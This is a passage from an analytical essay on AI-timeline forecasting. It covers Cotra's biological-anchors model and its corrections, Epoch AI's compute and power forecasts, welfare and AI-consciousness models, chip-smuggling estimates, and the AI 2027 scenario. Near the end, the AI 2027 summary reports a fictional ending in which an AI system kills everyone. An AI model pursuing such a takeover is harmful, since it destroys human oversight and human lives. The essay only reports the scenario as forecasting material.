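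According to Alexander, adding the loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043. He adds that the loop can't explain why progress had already been faster than Cotra forecast, since AI had barely begun to speed up research when he wrote. Davidson's model was far more elaborate than Cotra's, but it started from similar growth rates, which were too low.

### Twelve orders of magnitude

A simplified calculation shows how much those rates matter. Fix the training requirement at 10³⁵ operations, which is twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Assume constant growth and no help from AI. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, then

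years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(*g*).

Alexander puts the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected at 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch has since measured 10.7-fold annual growth. Counting from 2020, the crossing takes about 22 years at the slower rate (2042) and about 12 years at the faster rate (2032).

Effective compute has two components, physical compute and algorithms, which can be corrected separately. The assumed growth in physical compute below is the 3.6 assumed for effective compute divided by the 1.3 assumed for algorithms. By coincidence, the measured growth in physical compute alone is also 3.6.

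| Inputs | Physical compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson assumed | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Physical compute corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 18 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

The estimate of algorithmic progress was the larger of the two errors. Cotra and Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, which Alexander rightly calls impressive. They did not account for training runs getting longer, which explains part of the smaller error.

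The date is less sensitive to errors in the requirement. At growth of 3.6 times a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 1.8 years, and it would have to be wrong by a factor of about 300,000 to move the date as far as the two growth errors do together. This is why the odd anchors affected the forecast less than critics expected. Alexander adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the answer.

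But he exaggerates when he says that the choice of horizon hardly matters on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. A second and a year are seven and a half orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take more than 13 years to cover at the growth Cotra expected.

In reality, growth would not stay constant either. Crox estimates that companies can keep expanding their physical compute at the current pace only until around 2030, when building and running the next generation of systems would cost each of them close to a trillion dollars. He therefore slows the growth in his own scenarios.

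### Where the 1.3 came from

Cotra warned readers about this input in her report, in a passage that Alexander reprints: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She had thought less about it than about the model's other three main components.

Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 until each one matched AlexNet, the best such model of 2012, and counted the operations this took. The 2019 model needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had, which means the number required halved about every 16 months. Cotra knew of only one other attempt to measure algorithmic progress systematically, Grace's 2013 study of six fields. She chose to rely on a colleague's summary of it rather than examine it in detail, and that summary put the halving time between 13 and 36 months.

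Cotra then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found for image recognition. Many researchers had worked directly on that problem, which has a clear score, but nobody could yet optimise a transformative model, so she expected gains there to come indirectly. A transformative model might also require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision and movement. Cotra said that this adjustment left enormous room for judgement and that some readers would want to make the opposite one.

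They would have been right. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten depending on the task. By 2019 researchers had found most of the easy efficiency gains on a test as simple as AlexNet's, but there was still a lot to gain on the hardest tasks, which are the ones that matter for a forecast of transformative AI. Leaving the published figure alone would have helped only a little, because the simplified crossing still takes 18 years at 1.7 times a year.

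Some readers have a less charitable explanation. Cotra worked for a funder whose staff had some sense of which dates sounded respectable, and these readers suspect that if this input had pointed to 2030, she would have adjusted another one without intending to deceive anyone. That is hard to test. She had little freedom over this input because there was only one usable measurement, but plenty of the model's other inputs rested on judgement. I give more weight to the fact that she spent the least time on this input.

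The corrected figure may also need revision. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that the standard picture of effective compute is too simple because it assumes a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing power at every scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates how much of the gain came from particular inventions. It attributes a two- to threefold saving to one major design change, and a saving of less than 1.5 times to five other well-known changes combined. If much of the measured progress came from something other than better algorithms, such as better data, it may not continue at the same rate. Replacing 1.3 with 3.0 gives a report a better estimate than Cotra's, but the new number also needs a range.

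### Crox's recalculation

In Alexander's account of the correction, Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030. Crox's own account is more complicated, and his rates differ slightly from those in Alexander's review. He compares growth of about 2.5 times a year in the original interactive model with about 12 times in Epoch's data. His target is full economic automation, meaning AI that could do, at a competitive price, any task people were paid for in 2020.

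| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | around 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

After allowing for slower growth and other scenarios, Crox settles on a mean of 2030. His central scenario gives 2027 or 2028, his aggressive scenario gives 2026, and his conservative scenario gives 2035.

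The lower requirement changes the date more than the growth rates do, and the evidence for it is much weaker. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He estimated their effective compute at about 10²⁷ operations, partly by guessing the size of two models from the prices their developers charged. Davidson had estimated that automating all tasks would take six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1% of them. Crox applied that gap starting from 2.5% and arrived at a requirement of 2 × 10³² operations, compared with 10³⁶ in the original model.

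Crox writes that the true share might be 0.25% or 15%, and that either would shift the result substantially. The gap could also be one order of magnitude or twelve. He calls the update to the growth rates uncontroversial and the update to the requirement more debatable.

Alexander is too generous when he says that Cotra did almost everything right except for one parameter. The date near 2030 also depends on cutting the requirement by a factor of 5,000, and the purpose of the anchors was to estimate that requirement. Alexander supports the corrected date by saying that it matches "the current vibes", which compares it with what forecasters now believe. Epoch's data show that Cotra's growth rates were too low, but they can't yet show that 2030 is right.

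### Why the sensitivity checks missed it

Cotra discussed which parameters mattered most and gave readers tools for entering their own values. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, his plain-language summary, Karnofsky presented a range from aggressive to conservative assumptions. The medians ran from 2040 to 2090, so even the aggressive version had a later median than many forecasters give now. Alexander notes that the report gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the current median.

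A sensitivity check covers only the values somebody thinks of trying. If Cotra had tested algorithmic progress across her whole range, with halving times from 13 to 36 months, the crossing in the simplified calculation would have taken between 17 and 22 years. That difference is large enough to justify more work on this input. Epoch later measured a threefold improvement per year, which is a halving about every eight months and well outside her range. A formal check would have shown Cotra which input to study, but she would then have needed new measurements, which did not exist.

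Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave another reason. He argued that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for important variables, including algorithmic efficiency and the halving time of computing prices, when they should have been distributions that change over time. In an invented example, algorithmic progress has a 60% chance of being 1.3 times a year, a 25% chance of being 1.7 and a 15% chance of being 3.0, and everything else in the simplified calculation stays the same. The median is still 22 years, but there is now a 15% chance of crossing in 13 years, where the fixed value gave no such chance. An organisation that has to prepare for early arrival needs to know about that 15%.

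Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. Later modellers have followed the approach he recommended. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts probability distributions on its parameters and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. This helps only if the distributions are wide enough. If a modeller allows only for algorithms improving between 1.2 and 1.4 times a year, the simulation will never test a rate of 3.0, however many times it is run.

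The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist came closest to finding the fault in advance. He mainly objected that the whole model was essentially an extrapolation of Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper computing. If that trend continues long enough, developers can eventually afford any amount of computing the model might require, even enough to rerun evolution. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that a model is still useful if it calculates a date from them. He adds that AI now looks likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so this assumption mattered little.

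But nostalgebraist made the broader point that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers, which may be guesses. He mentioned algorithmic progress in passing as an example, quoting Cotra's admission that she had barely researched it. Muehlhauser recommends such admissions in his guidance on reasoning transparency, and this one let a careful reader find the weak spot, though it didn't correct the number. The summary posted with *Draft report on AI timelines* describes the 2020 training requirement as the report's main focus, and nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things.

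Someone commissioning a model can ask for a rough version in the first month, with a wide range for every input, and then assign research time to the inputs that most change the result. For Cotra's model, that would have meant less work on biology and perhaps a small study of algorithmic progress on language tasks.

### Whether the anchors measured anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thought that better inputs could not fix the method. He thought nobody could get a trustworthy number out of a process they don't understand, and that knowing a brain's computing power is little help in estimating how much a very different machine will need. He also expected new methods that forecasters could not represent as a steady gain in efficiency, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900, however hard they tried, but many people could by 1920.

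Yudkowsky also distrusted the date because forecasters tend to place AGI about thirty years ahead of whenever they are writing. In Alexander's 2022 paraphrase, Yudkowsky predicts that someone will publish another such estimate two years before the end of the world, and that it will be no more informative than the current one. Open Philanthropy answered that Cotra had tried to show that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have given a date around 2050. That makes it less likely that the date simply depended on when she wrote, but it is not evidence that the date was right. The earlier forecasts fit the thirty-year pattern only loosely. Moravec's two were 22 and 41 years ahead, and Kurzweil's and Legg's were a little under thirty. Kurzweil and Legg used a much cruder method than Cotra, but their dates are closer than hers to what many forecasters expect today.

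Alexander argues that the evidence since 2020 supports the method, because most of the improvement has come from more computing power, progress has been fairly smooth, and no new paradigm has replaced the one Cotra assumed. The main candidate for a new paradigm is letting a model use more computation on a question before it answers, a practice introduced around 2024. Alexander considers this a change, but not the upheaval that Yudkowsky predicted. Others think it supports Yudkowsky, because it raised performance without a matching increase in the amount of training, the quantity Cotra projected.

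Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date of 2050 was too late. He had argued that AI would arrive earlier, either because the existing approach would work sooner than Cotra thought or because researchers would find a better one if they faced a thirty-year wait. So far, the existing approach has worked sooner. His argument gave funders a reason to distrust the 2050 date, but it didn't include another date they could use.

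Karnofsky offered a more modest defence in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful, because he wanted limits on the plausible dates more than a best guess. The report has held up well as an upper limit. It gave a serious argument that transformative AI was likely this century, when many people would have dismissed the idea. It was much worse as a lower limit, and errors about the early dates matter more to a funder deciding how urgently to spend.

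### How errors multiply

After Alexander's 2026 review, a critic on LessWrong made a harsher attack on "report-based epistemology", by which he meant trusting a conclusion because of the effort, sources and good faith behind it. He accepted modelling the effects of malaria nets, where each step resembles something people have measured before. But he thought reports like Cotra's, and Rethink Priorities' estimates of animal welfare, used the same techniques on questions where nobody could make sensible guesses.

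His argument starts from Fermi estimation, in which someone guesses several quantities and multiplies them together. Suppose that there are five factors and that each guess is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale they add up like a random walk, and the typical total error grows with the square root of the number of steps:

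2^√5 ≈ 4.7.

That is a good result for five guesses, since the estimate would have been off by a factor of 32 if the errors had all been in the same direction. The critic himself tried to estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States this way and was off by about a factor of ten.

The errors don't cancel if one guess is far worse than the others. If four factors are each wrong by a factor of two and the fifth by a factor of 1,000, the typical total error is a little over 1,000, so care with the other four makes almost no difference. The critic thought that Cotra's anchors contained errors of this kind, and took the nematodes as a sign. Alexander had said that the extreme anchors cancel out, but this didn't reassure the critic, because a process that produces absurd values at both ends is suspect in the middle too. I think this is his best point. Cancelling extremes only show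 that the average is stable, and Crox later moved the requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude.

His calculation is too optimistic for a growth forecast, though, because an error in a yearly growth rate compounds every year, while an error in one of five multiplied factors counts only once. The measured rate of algorithmic progress is 2.3 times the assumed one. This gap is about the size of an ordinary Fermi error, and it compounds to a factor of more than 4,000 after ten years and more than ten million after twenty. The square-root rule also assumes independent errors, but Alexander found that Cotra's smaller errors were in the same direction as the large one.

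## Choosing questions that can be measured: Epoch AI, Rethink Priorities and policy think tanks

Cotra estimated how much computing power developers could buy each year and how much a transformative model would need. Anyone can check the estimate of what developers could buy against chip sales, electricity contracts and company accounts, but forecasters still have little except analogies with brains and evolution for estimating what the model would need. Several of Epoch's best-known reports address only the first kind of question, such as how large a training run could be in 2030, how much electricity it would draw and what it would cost.

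Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, explains why it chose a question that could be measured. Trends in computing power can't show when AI will match a skilled person at every cognitive task, because existing tests may leave out the tasks that AI finds hardest. On some tasks AI had not begun to improve, so there was no trend to extrapolate. Epoch thought the trends could still show the minimum to expect from AI, which was progress on the tasks where it was already improving and would probably keep improving.

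Some funders still need an answer to the large question. In a testimonial for Epoch AI's yearly review (Epoch AI, 2026), Muehlhauser, who now runs AI governance and policy grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, wrote that the funder's AI strategy still depended heavily on AI timelines, and that its staff often took parameter values from Epoch's reports for a new timelines analysis. The answers to smaller questions thus become inputs to a model of the large one. A utility deciding whether to build a power station can rely on the electricity forecast alone, but a funder deciding how urgently to spend has to combine it with somebody's judgement about what the computing power will achieve.

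### How large a training run could be in 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four possible constraints would allow, then looked for the lowest of these limits.

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (operations) | Main evidence |
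|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | forecasts of data-centre growth in the United States |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | manufacturers' plans for packaging and memory |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | the amount of text, images and video online |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | the time signals take to pass between chips |

Taking the four together, Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible. That is 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Power would likely be the first limit, followed by chips.

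The power estimate starts from about 40 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity in the United States. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Growth of 15% a year would bring the total to about 90 GW by 2030. Epoch expected ordinary internet and cloud services to take 60 GW of this, which leaves 30 GW for AI. It then assumed that the best-supplied company would hold a third of the AI capacity and could put 80% of its share into a single training run:

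30 GW × 0.33 × 0.80 ≈ 8 GW.

To find out how much power the run would need, Epoch scaled up from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations and 27 megawatts to train. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long, so the power needed would grow 24 times less than the computation:

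27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW.

The run fits with about 2 GW to spare, but that margin is uncertain because the 30 GW for AI is the difference between two much larger forecasts, and a small error in either one has a big effect. Without rounding, growth of 15% a year leaves 34 GW for AI, while 10% leaves 12 GW and 20% leaves 61 GW. Epoch thought anything from 10% to 30% achievable. The result also depends on the company using 80% of its capacity for the run. In later work on power demand, Epoch AI estimated that AI's electricity use splits about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If the company could spare only a third of its capacity for the run, the 8 GW would fall to 3.3 GW, which is too little.

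A run of this size would also occupy almost 20 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip in 2024, or their equivalent in newer models. If one company can get a fifth of the supply, the industry would have to provide about 100 million. Forecasts for 2024 were 2 million H100s at most. Epoch expected production to grow by 30% to 100% a year and each chip to get faster. The factories that etch the silicon had room to expand, but the bottlenecks were high-speed memory and packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor.

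Data has the widest range in the table. Epoch put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 15 trillion in the largest known training set. To add pictures and video, it had to estimate how many text tokens an image is equivalent to. It used 22, within a range of 2 to 290 that it called "an extremely rough guess". So even a report on measurable questions can contain a number that nobody has measured. This guess had a limited effect on the report's conclusions, since power and chips were likely to run short before data did.

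The latency ceiling exists because each training step has to finish before the next can begin. A larger model has more layers for signals to pass through, which makes every step slower, so fewer steps fit in a run of fixed length.

### Why several likely conditions can be unlikely together

Suppose that power, chips, data and latency each have an 80% chance of permitting a run of a given size, and that the four are independent. The chance that all of them permit it is

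0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

Each constraint looks likely to be met on its own, but the run is more likely to fail than to succeed. For an 80% chance overall, each constraint would need about a 95% chance of being met. Ceilings on the size of a run combine in the same way. If power and chips each have an even chance of allowing a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, and the two are independent, the chance that both allow it is one in four. Modellers therefore usually estimate the combined ceiling with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each of the four ceilings and takes the lowest. Simply taking the lowest of the four central estimates would give too high a figure.

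Epoch's model includes correlations between the four constraints, listed in an appendix to the 2024 report, because treating them as independent would be too pessimistic. Growth in power capacity and growth in chip production have a correlation of 0.5, since investors who pay for chips will also pay for electricity. Training runs get longer when power or chips are scarce, which slightly relieves the shortage. If the four constraints were perfectly correlated, the chance of clearing all of them would be 80%, the same as for each one alone. With partial correlation, it lies somewhere between 80% and the 41% that independence would give. The correlations are Epoch's own judgements, each with a one-line reason, and reviewers of such a model should examine them as closely as the growth rates.

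Epoch left out a fifth condition, whether anyone would pay for the run. It estimated that the chips would cost around $200 billion, but said that willingness to pay was outside the report's scope. That was reasonable for a study of technical feasibility, but many readers will have taken the result as a forecast. If there were also an independent 80% chance that someone would pay, the joint probability would fall from 41% to 33%.

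### The 2025 report and what has happened since

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch reversed the question by extrapolating the trends first and then asking whether any argument for a slowdown was strong enough to override them. Epoch's summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, considers six such arguments, including that data will run out, electricity will be scarce and investors will lose patience. Epoch found none compelling. It expected no power bottleneck before 2028 and thought companies could solve a later one with solar panels and batteries, off-grid gas generators, and training spread over several sites.

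The table compares the two reports with more recent figures from Epoch AI. The largest publicly known training run is xAI's Grok 4. The power and cost figures in the last column are for a single Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses.

| | 2024 report, for 2030 | 2025 report, for 2030 | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (operations) | 2 × 10²⁹ | about 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
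| Power for the largest run | about 6 GW | about 10 GW | 1.1 GW |
| Cost of the computing cluster | about $200 billion | about $200 billion | $35 billion |

At the growth rates in the 2025 report, each recent figure would reach the 2030 value in three to four years, so the forecasts are roughly on course. The first row is the least certain, because companies now rarely disclose how much computation they use, and there may already have been larger training runs than Grok 4's.

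There are also signs of strain. Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In May 2026, an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that demand for using AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them, which could undermine the assumption that a company can devote 80% of its chips to training. The missing fifth condition has also become relevant. A June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, further growth would depend on lenders and shareholders.

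Epoch's numbers also suggest that the trend may not last until 2030. According to the 2025 report, the computing power used in training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.3-fold. Epoch saw no conflict, since the largest run used 2.5% of the stock. But the 2024 report estimated that one run could use at most about 26%. At these growth rates, the largest run would reach that limit in three to four years, in 2028 or 2029. Longer runs or simpler arithmetic would postpone the date, although the 2025 report expects the length of runs to level off.

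Because Epoch showed its working, readers can also catch its mistakes. One box in *AI in 2030* estimates AI's electricity use by starting from 10 terawatt-hours in 2023 and doubling that every year. It gives 640 terawatt-hours for 2030, or 2.4% of world demand, but seven doublings of 10 make 1,280. The emissions figure in the same box, 124 million tonnes at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, corresponds to only 310 terawatt-hours, or the 1.2% of demand that the report gives elsewhere. These errors don't affect the forecast of training runs, but anyone quoting the report on climate has to choose between figures that differ by a factor of up to four.

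The forecasts of AI capabilities depend on benchmarks. Epoch extrapolated past scores and expected AI to solve FrontierMath as early as 2027. As of January 2026, AI models had collectively solved 17 of the 48 private problems in the benchmark's hardest tier. By September the tier was saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The forecast was too cautious, but much closer than most experts would have been a few years earlier.

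Epoch was less sure what high scores would mean for people's work. It predicted that AI assistants would make scientists at least 10–20% more productive at desk-based tasks, based on the experience of programmers. Six of the seven programmer studies it cited found gains of 20–70%. The seventh found a 20% slowdown, and Epoch conceded that this study arguably used the most thorough method. The report's evidence is strongest for computing power, weaker for test scores and weakest for productivity.

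### GATE, a model of the whole economy

Epoch also takes on large questions. In 2025 it released *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), an interactive model for exploring how automation could affect the entire economy. The model has a feedback loop like the one in Davidson's takeoff model, in which automation raises output and the economy can then invest more in chips and research.

Four assumptions do most of the work:

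- AI can do a larger share of tasks as effective compute rises, and the user sets how much full automation requires.
- Tasks complement each other, so the ones that AI can't yet do hold back the rest.
- A single far-sighted planner decides how much of the economy's output to invest.
- Investing very quickly costs extra, because factories and power stations take time to build.

To see the effect of the second assumption, suppose that every product needs 100 tasks in fixed proportions, and that each task takes the same amount of labour. If AI does 50 of them at no cost and the workers move to the other 50, output doubles. Output grows tenfold once AI can do 90 tasks and a hundredfold at 99. GATE allows some substitution between tasks, which reduces the effect, but the largest gains still come when AI can do nearly all tasks. For a much earlier stage, *AI in 2030* estimated that doubling output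 on half of all remote-work tasks would add 7–10% to GDP.

In GATE the planner foresees those later gains and invests early to reach them. According to Epoch AI, this can lead to explosive growth, with over a fifth of yearly output reinvested in AI, even when it is uncertain how much of the economy AI can automate. Real investors are less likely to behave this way because they compete with each other, can't capture most of the benefit and may run out of credit. Epoch says the model still needs calibrating with real data before it can produce realistic predictions.

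The first assumption also brings back the computing power needed to automate everything, a number that the scaling reports had avoided. GATE is useful for finding out which assumptions lead to explosive growth, and an economist who doubts the result can change them one at a time, but a policymaker should not quote its output as a forecast.

### Rethink Priorities and questions without instruments

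Rethink Priorities used similar methods on questions that measurement cannot settle. A funder choosing between helping hens and helping people needs some way to compare their suffering. In *Welfare Range Estimates* (2023), a team led by the philosopher Bob Fischer compared the welfare ranges of eleven kinds of farmed animals with that of humans. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst an animal can feel, and the human range is set at 1.

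The team assumed that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experience. It then searched the scientific literature for evidence of more than 90 traits that might be connected with the intensity of experience, such as play and anxiety-like behaviour. It used several different models to turn the traits into a welfare range. The team ran simulations, combined the results and adjusted them for the probability that the species feels anything.

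| Animal | Median welfare range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

At the median, relieving the worst suffering of three chickens counts as much as relieving that of one person. At the bottom of the range, it takes 500 chickens.

The main objection is that nobody has shown that an animal with more of these traits feels more intensely. A count of traits may measure how much an animal resembles a human, or how thoroughly biologists have studied it. Counting neurons instead would put a chicken well below 0.01, and no experiment can show which method is right. Epoch can compare a forecast of power demand with the electricity that data centres later use, but Rethink Priorities will never be able to check its estimates this way. Defenders answer that a funder who gives money to hens or to people has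 already chosen a ratio, and that it's better to write it down. That is a good reason to make the estimate but not to trust the median, and a grant that looks worthwhile only at 0.332 depends on the team having chosen the right models.

Rethink Priorities addressed an even harder question in *Initial Results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which weighs the evidence that AI systems are conscious. Its researchers represented 13 stances on consciousness rather than choosing between theories. Some stances come from scientific theories and others from more general views, such as that consciousness requires a living body. Under each stance, certain features of a system count as evidence, and more than 200 observable indicators help determine whether the system has those features. Experts judged which indicators were present. The model then updated a starting probability under each stance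 and averaged the results, giving more weight to the stances that experts found more plausible.

The evidence was against consciousness in 2024 large language models, but not decisively. It was much stronger against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and it favoured consciousness in chickens and, overwhelmingly, in humans. The final probabilities depend heavily on the starting probability the researchers had to choose, so the comparison between systems is more informative than any single percentage.

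Critics can object that averaging makes little sense when the stances contradict each other. If consciousness requires a living body, a language model's fluent conversation is no evidence of it, but the lack of a body doesn't matter if the right kind of information processing is enough. The average describes how experts divide their confidence, and it could change a lot if a different group supplied the weights. Language models also learn from human writing, so they can show many outward signs of consciousness whether or not they are conscious. The ranking of the four systems is what most people would have guessed. The model is more useful for showing which disagreements separate people who think AI consciousness is plausible from people who don't, which was also one of Open Philanthropy's reasons for writing reports.

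### Estimates that end in recommendations

Open Philanthropy's reports seldom proposed policies because their most important reader was Open Philanthropy itself. Think tanks usually publish estimates because they want a government to act on them.

The RAND report *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (Pilz, Mahmood and Heim, 2025) extrapolates the growth in chip supply to estimate that the world's AI data centres could need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. It uses these figures to argue that the United States should remove obstacles to new power supply, because companies might otherwise build data centres abroad.

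Epoch's 2024 report had estimated that only 30 GW would be available for AI in the United States in 2030. If America keeps about half of the world's AI capacity, as Epoch later assumed, RAND's figure implies more than 160 GW there. Most of the gap comes from the difference in method. Epoch had limited growth to what utilities and independent analysts were forecasting, and called that conservative. RAND let chip supply grow and calculated how much electricity the chips would use. So far, growth has been closer to RAND's forecast. In January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, AI's power capacity worldwide was comparable to the peak demand of New York State, which is around 30 GW. *AI in 2030* projected that total AI power would grow between 1.5- and 2-fold a year, which would bring it to 68 to 120 GW by January 2028, so RAND's figure for 2027 may be slightly low. Neither method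 shows whether the grid can deliver the power the chips would need in 2030.

Estimates of chip smuggling show how a number can change the case for a policy. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the number smuggled in has to be estimated because smugglers don't report their sales. In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a best guess that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly the low thousands, would reach China that year. It attributed the trade at that point mostly to independent entrepreneurs but gave reasons to expect larger and better-organised efforts. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* estimated how many chips smugglers could move if people linked to China tried to do it on a large scale, and proposed six measures to make that less likely.

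By 2025 the condition seemed to have been met. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which CNAS produced with IAPS. They combined public evidence with a probabilistic model and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips had reached China in 2024 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests*, 2025). Their median estimate was about 140,000. They concluded that smuggling significantly undermined American policy and called for better enforcement.

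Whether this conclusion follows depends on where the true number falls in the range. In September 2024, the world's largest AI data centre had computing power equal to about 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. If smugglers moved 10,000 chips, they supplied a tenth of that capacity, spread over many buyers, whereas 140,000 chips would exceed it. The lower bound alone therefore doesn't justify the word "significantly", but the paper also cites China's long record of smuggling American technology and the strong incentives to smuggle AI chips.

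In 2026 Epoch AI tested the estimate by building its own model. Its result was somewhat higher than that of CNAS, but each median fell well within the other's confidence interval. The two models share much of their evidence, so they could agree and both be wrong, and a different kind of source is a better check. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* provides one in an analysis of customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. At about $30,000 for an H100, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 107,000 chips, or fewer once the rest of each server is counted. Customs records can differ for reasons other than smuggling, and Epoch claims only that the pattern is consistent with it. But the difference covers only one route over two years, and it already suggests quantities far above the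 bottom of the CNAS range.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips named in trade records and other documents over six months. It said its findings almost certainly understated the true volume. A count like this is hard to dispute but gives only a minimum. A model can estimate the total, but it depends on assumptions about unobserved chips. Officials need the documents to prosecute a company and an estimate of the total to set an enforcement budget.

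Some recommendations don't depend much on how many chips are smuggled. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, studies the tactics that smugglers combine. It proposes certified distributors, approved shipping companies and digital records that follow each consignment. These measures would close the same gaps whether 50,000 or 300,000 chips pass through them each year, but the government would still need an estimate to decide whether they are worth the burden on honest exporters.

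## Writing scenarios: AI 2027 and the scenario sets made for governments

Knowing how much electricity AI may use in 2030 gives an official little idea of what running a health service will be like that year. Scenarios describe what that world might be like, including who controls the best AI systems, what those systems do to jobs, and how rival governments respond. Since 2025, authors have written them in two main ways. The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, published a single story that dates almost every event. The British government and the OECD each published a set of several futures and declined to say how likely any of them was.

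### One story with dates

AI 2027 appeared in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project, and Scott Alexander, who had reviewed Bio Anchors, wrote the prose. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI systems to speed up its own research. By March 2027 it has an AI that writes code better than its staff, which leads within months to systems that far outperform people at nearly every mental task. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is not far behind. Late in 2027 the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain and the American government keep racing, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, they slow down to build a system they can understand, and people survive.

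Five research supplements accompany the story, covering computing power, when coding might be fully automated, how fast AI would progress after that, what goals AI systems might acquire, and how secure AI companies are. The authors also published the code for their simulations. They counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks, far more than the supplements alone could have attracted.

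According to the AI 2027 website, the authors wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they threw it away and started again. They weren't aiming for a particular ending, and they added the hopeful one afterwards. The timelines model did not generate the plot. When the authors later needed a curve to compare with real progress, they picked a typical simulation run from among those that reached full coding automation in March 2027. Other runs produced many other dates, and none of the authors considered 2027 the median.

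A flaw in the model therefore doesn't refute the story, but the model can't support most of the story either. For example, the supplements contain no simulation showing that a committee would vote to slow down or that China would be a few months behind.

### The timelines model

Outsiders have most closely examined the timelines supplement, which is mainly the work of Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. It estimates when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. Their preferred method extrapolated scores on a test of AI research tasks until they levelled off, then added time for each gap between doing well on the test and doing the real job.

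Their simpler method extended METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The calculation had five steps:

1. Start from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025.
2. Choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half. Lifland chose ten years, because METR's test tasks are tidier than real work.
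3. Choose how fast the time horizon grows. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, within a range of 2.5 to 9. The authors put roughly 40% of the probability on steady doubling and another 40% on each doubling taking 10% less time than the last.
4. Add a few months for the system to become cheap enough.
5. Shorten the wait to allow for the help that AI gives to researchers along the way.

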